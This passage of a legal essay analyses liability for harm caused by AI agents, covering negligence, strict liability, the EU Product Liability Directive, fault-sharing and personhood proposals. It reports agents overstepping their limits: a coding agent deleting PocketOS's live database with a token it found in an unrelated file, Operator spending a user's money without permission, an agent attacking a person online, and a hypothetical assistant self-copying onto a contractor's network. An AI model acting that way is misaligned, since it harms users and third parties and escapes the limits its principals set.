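Herbosch compares negligence with strict liability by asking who can reduce the harm. Under a negligence rule, a developer that has taken reasonable care pays nothing, and the victim bears the remaining loss. This makes sense when the victim can also take precautions. For example, a client who replaces his lawyer with an AI tool has chosen to rely on it, and if the developer has explained its limits, he can avoid using it for difficult questions.

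A cyclist hit by a self-driving car had no such choice. Making her bear the loss does nothing to prevent future accidents, so Herbosch would make the developer strictly liable to her. Strict liability may also be better for users of very complex systems, because nobody can give them enough information to judge the risks. Operators would remain liable only for negligence, but the more they knew, the higher the standard of care would be. For a simple, well-explained system, that standard could come close to strict liability.

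The scale on which firms use AI agents is another reason for strict liability. Suppose an agent harms a stranger once in 100,000 tasks and no reasonable precaution would lower that rate. At 1,000 tasks a day, it harms someone about every 100 days. At a million tasks a day, it harms ten people a day. The firm has been equally careful in both cases, and under a negligence rule it owes nothing in either. Strict liability would make the firm consider whether the extra tasks were worth the extra injuries.

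Herbosch's main reservation is that developers do not receive all the benefits of their systems. If self-driving cars reduce accidents overall, making their developers pay for every remaining accident could discourage a technology that saves lives. Herbosch would address this through compulsory insurance or public money, so that victims do not bear the losses from a technology that makes everyone else safer.

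### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive is closer to strict liability than American design-defect law is. It replaces the 1985 directive and covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but need not prove that the developer was careless.

Software is a product under the directive, whether the customer installs it or uses it online, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Someone who only operates a system is not its manufacturer but may become one by substantially modifying it.

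A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after the sale. According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale, but not if it came from software or updates within their control.

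The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use.

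If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can also benefit from a presumption by showing that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

The stove case would be much easier to bring under these rules. The resident could ask for the developer's logs and argue that an agent that lights an unattended stove is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. Unless national law removes the defence, the developer could still argue that the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control was not enough to discover the defect. Because this test refers to the most advanced knowledge available, a published experiment in which agents misused appliances would probably defeat that argument.

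Each member state must transpose the directive into national law, also by 9 December 2026. A claimant in a country that misses the deadline cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. She would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. English law still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old directive, and it is unclear whether software supplied on its own is a product under that Act.

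A second measure, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped claimants who had to prove fault. The European Commission's 2022 proposal included disclosure rules and a presumption that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and formally did so that October. Fault claims therefore remain under national law, without the proposed presumption.

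### Pure financial loss

An agent that exceeds its instructions is more likely to cost someone money than to injure them. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation mentions OpenAI's Operator, which reportedly spent a user's money without permission, and warns that the same safeguard failure might have allowed much larger purchases. Lawyers call a financial loss purely economic when it does not result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. Negligence and product liability usually do not cover such losses.

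The English case of *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) illustrates the limit on recovering lost profits in negligence. Workmen carelessly cut a cable and stopped the power to a factory. The owner recovered £368 for damage to the metal in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It could not recover £1,767 in profit on four further batches that it was unable to make during the power cut, even though that loss was just as foreseeable.

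One reason for the rule is that financial losses spread. If an agent's error closes a busy port for a day, thousands of businesses lose money, and the total may bear no relation to the fault. Another reason is that a buyer and a seller can allocate the risk of a disappointing product by contract. This reason is weaker for a consumer who accepts standard terms, and it does not apply to a stranger to the contract.

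Abungu's proposal and the EU directive both exclude purely economic loss. The table applies where the claimant has proved causation and either fault or a defect.

| Loss | American negligence | American product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns from the stove | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fire damage to the resident's furniture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Family photographs that an agent deletes | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes, for financial loss |
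| A sponsorship that the user did not want | Usually no | No | No |
| Sales that a nearby shop loses while the street is closed | Usually no | No | No |

The rule is an obstacle to Yao's analysis of the Davos sponsorship. Yao suggests the developer may be liable for letting an agent commit its user to large payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Those are sensible precautions, and the loss was foreseeable. But Heyneman lost only money, so he would probably have to sue in contract, where the vendor's own terms may limit its liability.

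The main exception covers careless statements. Jake Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss from Air Canada because he had reasonably relied on what its chatbot told him. A user could try the same claim if an agent wrongly told her that a booking was refundable. The exception would not help her if the agent made the booking without asking, because she would not have relied on a statement. Courts also sometimes allow recovery where the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's finances, so a firm that sells an agent as a personal investment manager is more exposed to liability than one that sells a general assistant.

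Whether liability for fault covers purely financial loss can vary by country. In *Spandeck Engineering v Defence Science & Technology Agency* (2007), the Singapore Court of Appeal adopted a single test of duty in negligence for every kind of loss. Financial loss is therefore not automatically excluded, but the claimant must still show a close enough relationship with the defendant. French fault law has no general bar on purely financial loss, whereas the main German provision protects only listed interests, such as health and property.

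Hugging Face might have the same problem in an American negligence claim. Its largest costs may have been staff time and outside investigators, and courts disagree about whether interference with data counts as damage to property. The claim would be simpler if OpenAI's agents had physically damaged Hugging Face's servers, even if the repairs had cost less than the investigation.

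## Dividing responsibility among developers, operators and principals

Several firms usually contribute to what an AI agent does, so a claimant who can prove carelessness or a defect may face several defendants who blame one another. Courts and scholars divide the loss by considering who controlled the means, who benefited from the activity, who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and who knew of the risk.

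Suppose a dentist tells a scheduling agent to fill the gaps in her calendar. The agent moves 40 appointments without asking anyone, and a patient with an infected tooth waits an extra week and ends up in hospital.

The developer had most of the control over the means, because it determined how the agent would pursue a goal. But the dentist controlled the agent's access, and she could have let it read the calendar but not change anything.

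The dentist earns more when her calendar is full, so it seems fair that she should pay for harm the agent causes while filling it. This is a common justification for vicarious liability. But the developer also benefits, and with 10,000 subscribers it may earn far more from the agent than any one dentist does.

Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) is the classic source for putting a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If the developer can add a confirmation step for $50,000, the cost is $5 for each of its 10,000 customers. A dentist who instead pays a receptionist $30 an hour to check the calendar for an hour a week spends $1,560 a year. The developer can prevent the loss more cheaply here, but the dentist could if the agent had relied on an out-of-date patient list that the dentist could have replaced in a minute.

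Knowledge of the risk can be a reason to hold either the developer or the dentist responsible. The developer sees complaints from thousands of practices, and the dentist knows which of her patients cannot wait. The case against the dentist is much stronger if the agent moved patients' appointments last month and she left it running.

The principles conflict less than they seem to, because the law uses them for different purposes. Negligence takes account of control, knowledge and the burden of precautions. Benefit matters most when nobody was careless, and in those cases it supports vicarious or strict liability.

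### The client and the contractor

A person who hires an independent contractor is generally not vicariously liable for the contractor's torts. If an electrician carelessly starts a fire that spreads next door, the neighbour sues the electrician, not the homeowner. The electrician decides how to do the work, runs her own business, and can include the cost of insurance in her price. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), job applicants alleged that a doctor had assaulted them during medical examinations the bank had arranged. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank was not vicariously liable because the doctor was in business on his own account.

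The rule has important exceptions. The client may be liable if:

- it was careless itself, for example in choosing an incompetent contractor;
- it kept control over the part of the work that caused the injury;
- it owed the victim a duty that it could not delegate, as the UK Supreme Court held in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), where a pupil suffered a brain injury during a swimming lesson that a contractor ran for her school;
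- the work was exceptionally dangerous.

American courts recognise so many exceptions to the rule that in 1937 the Supreme Court of Minnesota called it "primarily important as a preamble to the catalog of its exceptions".

Yao compares a user who sets only the goal to a contractor's client. The comparison works well for a traveller who gives a travel firm's software assistant a city and dates and asks it to book her a hotel. The contractor is the travel firm, not its software. The firm has taken on the job, runs the system, deals with the hotels and keeps the records, and it can be sued and can buy insurance.

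The comparison is much weaker for a bookkeeper who installs an agent on his own computer and gives it his clients' passwords. No other business has agreed to keep the books. He chose the tool, decided what it could access and could have switched it off, so he is more like someone who rents a digger and drives it himself.

Many users fall between the traveller and the bookkeeper, because they give instructions to an agent that runs on the vendor's servers. *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946) is a useful analogy. A harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm that loaded and unloaded ships, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The firm could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. The House of Lords held the harbour authority vicariously liable because it was still the driver's employer. An AI vendor has similar control over how its model works,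 and can change the model without asking subscribers. But the case only helps to decide which firm had control, since software, unlike the crane driver, cannot commit a tort.

A user who does count as a contractor's client may avoid vicarious liability, but she can still be liable for her own carelessness. A homeowner who leaves the keys to her neighbour's flat next to the fuse box is careless whether the electrician is her employee or a contractor. A user who gives an agent access that its task does not require makes much the same mistake.

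### The deletion of PocketOS's data

Access was the main problem when a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where programmers test changes before customers see them, when it found that some login credentials did not match.

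The agent's fix for the mismatch was to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It looked for an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single command, which deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

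At first, the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, rental businesses had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's power. Crane writes that every Railway token has complete power over an account and that users had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says customers could already limit a token to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Both may be partly right. The tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work, but he doesn't mention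 one that can only manage domains. A token limited to the staging environment would have protected the live database, but one for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete its data.

The table shows what each party controlled. The precautions are possibilities that a claimant could raise, and no court has ruled on them.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have done | What it knew beforehand |
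|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model developer | How readily the model would delete data on a guess | Trained the model to ask before deleting data | Probably that models can exceed instructions, but nothing about PocketOS's files |
| Cursor's maker | The tool's standing instructions and approval steps | Blocked commands that delete cloud data until a human approved them | According to Crane, a bug reported in December 2025 that let agents ignore restrictions |
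| Railway, the cloud provider | What a token allowed and how quickly a deletion took effect | Delayed deletions that came through its API | That its API deleted data at once and that AI agents used its platform |
| PocketOS, the operator and principal | The choice of tool, the agent's access and its own spare copies | Kept the token out of the agent's reach and a recent copy of the data elsewhere | That it had created the token, though Crane says not how much the token could do |

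Railway could probably have prevented the loss most cheaply. Its website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API did not. Railway added the same undo period to the API within days of the accident. Tom's Hardware described Railway's explanation as an apparent admission of some culpability. An American claimant generally could not use the change to prove fault, but she could point to the website's undo period, which predated the accident.

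PocketOS could also have taken the fairly cheap precaution of keeping a daily copy with a different provider, which would have limited the damage from an AI agent, a hacker or a careless employee. Crane replies that Railway advertised its backups as protection for customers' data. That is a reasonable complaint against Railway but a weaker answer to PocketOS's own customers, who had no say in where PocketOS kept their bookings.

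The case against Cursor's maker depends partly on its advertising. Crane quotes documentation promising guardrails that "can stop shell executions or tool calls" capable of destroying live systems. If that promise was false, a customer who relied on it could sue for misrepresentation or breach of contract. The case against Anthropic is harder to assess because a claimant would have to identify training that would have made this deletion less likely. Nobody has suggested that anyone at the four companies wanted the data deleted.

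### Sharing a loss of $100,000

Suppose one rental business loses $100,000 in trade before Railway restores the data, and a court holds all four companies liable despite the usual limits on recovering purely financial loss in negligence. The court assigns 20 per cent of the fault to the model developer, 30 per cent to the coding-tool maker, 10 per cent to the cloud provider and 40 per cent to PocketOS. These shares are invented, and a real court might well assign more to the cloud provider.

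Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the customer has to collect $20,000, $30,000, $10,000 and $40,000 separately. Under joint liability, each defendant owes the whole $100,000, although the customer cannot collect more than that in total. She could demand everything from the cloud provider, which could then recover $90,000 from the other three through a claim for contribution.

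The difference between the two rules matters most when a defendant cannot pay. If PocketOS is insolvent and has no insurance, several liability leaves the customer $40,000 short. Under joint liability, the other three defendants normally cover that $40,000 in proportion to their own shares, a ratio of 2 to 3 to 1.

| | Everyone can pay | PocketOS insolvent, several liability | PocketOS insolvent, joint liability |
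|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | $20,000 | $20,000 | $33,333 |
| Coding-tool maker | $30,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Cloud provider | $10,000 | $10,000 | $16,667 |
| PocketOS | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Loss left with the customer | $0 | $40,000 | $0 |

English law makes defendants jointly liable when they cause the same indivisible damage. In California, defendants are still jointly liable for economic losses, though not for losses such as pain and suffering. In Texas, a defendant is generally jointly liable only if it bears more than half of the fault, and none of these four does. With PocketOS insolvent, the same customer would collect $100,000 in California and $60,000 in Texas.

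Joint liability makes the cloud provider pay almost 17 per cent of the loss for 10 per cent of the fault, but several liability is harder on the customer, who was not at fault. Joint liability also gives a large supplier a reason to care whether the small businesses that connect agents to its service carry insurance. The argument for joint liability is weaker if the customer was also careless, for example if she could have printed Saturday's bookings on Friday, as she had promised her insurer, but didn't.

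### Contracts and insurance

The parties may have agreed in advance to divide the loss differently. PocketOS had commercial relationships with Cursor's maker and Railway, while the rental business dealt only with PocketOS. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the coding-tool maker's terms contain these clauses:

1. A disclaimer states that it does not promise the agent will work safely.
2. A liability cap limits what it owes PocketOS to one year's fees, or $2,400.
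3. An indemnity requires PocketOS to repay it for anything it has to pay to outsiders because of PocketOS's use of the tool.

If the customer collects $30,000 from the coding-tool maker, the indemnity lets the maker claim that sum from PocketOS, which then bears $70,000 instead of $40,000. If PocketOS is insolvent, the indemnity is worth little and the maker bears the loss. The cap limits what PocketOS can recover for its own losses, and a carefully drafted cap may also limit its claim for contribution.

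None of these clauses reduces what the coding-tool maker owes the customer, because she never agreed to them, and a contract generally cannot take away the rights of someone who is not a party to it. Under the hire contract in *Mersey Docks*, the crane driver was to be the stevedores' employee, but the House of Lords did not treat that clause as settling who was liable to the injured man.

But the customer agreed to PocketOS's terms. If they limit its liability to three months' fees at $500 a month, she may recover only $1,500 from PocketOS. She would have to rely on negligence claims against the other three companies, and the rule on purely financial loss might defeat those claims. A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot has neither problem, because she has signed nothing and suffered a physical injury.

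Courts do not enforce every contractual limit on liability. In England, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and many of its other exclusions must be reasonable. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, although parties may still limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. Evidence that someone at a firm meant to cause harm could therefore make a damages cap unenforceable, even if the cap would have applied had the firm only been careless.

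Insurance exclusions can leave a defendant without the money to pay a victim, even though the defendant still owes the full amount. Standard American business liability policies cover damage to tangible property, which they define to exclude electronic data, so PocketOS would need separate cover for technology errors or cyber losses. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to add a standard exclusion for harm from generative AI.

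### Mobley v. Workday

A court can treat a software vendor as its customers' legal agent even if the vendor describes itself as only a supplier. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and says he was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday rather than the employers for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

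In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was an agent of the employers using its tools. Federal discrimination statutes define an "employer" to include an employer's agent, and she held that this covers a firm to which employers delegate a traditional function, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's tools took part in those decisions and did not simply apply the employers' criteria. She rejected his other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not adequately alleged that it found workers for employers.

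Judge Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading CVs, because the test concerns the function the employer delegated, not how the agent performs it. At the hearing, she asked about a vendor that knows its tool rejects everyone who attended a historically black college, when the employers using it do not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Nobody would then be liable for it unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

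Judge Lin's answer is attractive because it puts liability on the company that has the knowledge, but it may not extend to ordinary contract or tort cases. Under the Restatement, an agent acts under the principal's control, whereas Judge Lin treated the employers' lack of tight control over Workday as a reason to hold Workday separately liable. She was also interpreting statutes that expressly mention agents. Mobley's continuing federal claims are for disparate impact, which covers practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group and does not require proof of intent.

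Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that on 22 June 2026 Judge Lin let claims against Workday under California's discrimination law continue. She held that an agent is directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, so Workday's liability does not depend on whether an employer is also liable.

The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) says Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" at this step. More than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 to break up that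 group and to refuse separate class actions over race, sex, age and disability.

Workday argues that recruiters decide whom to reject and that each customer chooses which features to switch on, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says applicants reported the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If Workday is right about the features, many applicants may have no claim, because the software never scored them. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. It has not yet decided whether Workday was an agent or whether its tools discriminated.

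### Duties for the system itself

*Law-Following AI* (2025), an article by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons with rights. In high-stakes settings such as government, developers would have to build agents that obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law and refuse a principal's orders to break that law. The article argues that current models can read laws in ordinary language, so engineers no longer have to translate each rule into code.

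This proposal would help most where a principal wants something illegal or where a system notices that its plan is unlawful and continues anyway. It would have helped PocketOS less. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Such explanations are unreliable, but if this one was accurate, the agent could have known every relevant statute and still made the same mistake.

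Under several liability, imposing a duty on the system could reduce what the victim recovers. If a jury assigned 25 per cent of the fault for the $100,000 loss to the agent, the human defendants would owe only $75,000, and nobody would pay the rest. A legislature that imposed duties on systems would therefore need to state which person or company pays the system's share.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues try to give AI systems both an identity and assets. They imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's connection without permission. When the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can tell which one made the decision.

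Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identity connects each act to a human, which a court needs before it can ask whether anyone was careless. Thick identity sorts the systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can give each unit an incentive to behave. They argue that holding only humans liable would be like having a legal system that could punish Walmart for a murder by an employee but never the employee. Often the employer could not have known about or prevented the employee's plan.

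Their solution is the "A-corp", a corporation that humans own and AI agents run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. It would work as follows:

1. The human owner gives an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the law recognises an act as the A-corp's only if it carries that certificate.
2. The manager can give other agents limited permission to act for the A-corp.
3. The A-corp holds the money and computing power that its agents need to pursue their goals.
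4. If the A-corp has to pay damages, it has less money for those goals, so its managers have a reason to take precautions and to exclude agents that might waste its assets.

Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to run out of money and disappear, leaving those whose agents pursue a coherent set of goals.

The certificate is the more convincing part of the proposal, since a victim could use it to trace an act to a human owner. The financial incentive depends on how much the A-corp has to lose. Suppose an A-corp with $20,000 is considering a task with a 30 per cent chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and a $10,000 precaution would remove the risk. The precaution is worthwhile for society because the expected harm is $30,000. But the A-corp can lose only $20,000, so its expected loss is $6,000 and it does better to skip the precaution. Minimum assets or compulsory insurance would reduce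 this problem. The proposal still relies on human liability, because owners remain responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

### Someone to enforce against

Shruti Rajagopalan argues that proposals for AI personhood focus on the wrong question. She calls personhood "neither necessary nor sufficient" in the abstract of her paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. The law has given legal personality to corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic charitable endowments and rivers, but each acts through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that corporate officers can be personally liable for what they do on the company's behalf.

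Rajagopalan tests agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability against three kinds of deployment: those where one firm builds and runs the agent, those where the developer and deployer are separate but known, and those where neither can be identified. All five fail in the third kind because there is nobody to hold responsible. The PocketOS deletion involved separate but known companies, so a claimant would at least know whom to sue. Scott Shambaugh was in a worse position after an AI agent attacked him online, because its operator stayed anonymous.

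Making such an agent a legal person would give a claimant a defendant to name but, as Rajagopalan points out, no representative, no assets and no way to stop the agent. She would adapt rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. Her scheme has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability throughout the system's life, and suspension. AI Frontiers also recommends IDs and registration so that victims can trace harm to a responsible party, though it describes work on such infrastructure as early-stage.

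Her objection is strongest against proposals that would give a system legal status and nothing else. An A-corp would have human owners and could have substantial assets, so it partly answers the objection. The remaining disagreement is whether the law should try to influence the agents directly or only the people behind them. A victim who needs compensation gains more from Rajagopalan's approach, because a registered owner with insurance can pay whether or not the agent responds to incentives.

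The people most likely to cause harm may not register their agents. Aircraft are hard to hide, but anyone with a suitable computer can run a copy of a freely available model. Cloud providers and payment companies could refuse to serve unregistered agents, which would catch many of them. Arbel and colleagues similarly propose making access to American markets and computing power depend on compliance. Some victims would still have nobody to sue. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau uses a levy on motor insurers to compensate people injured by uninsured and untraced drivers, and a similar fund could cover injuries from untraceable agents.
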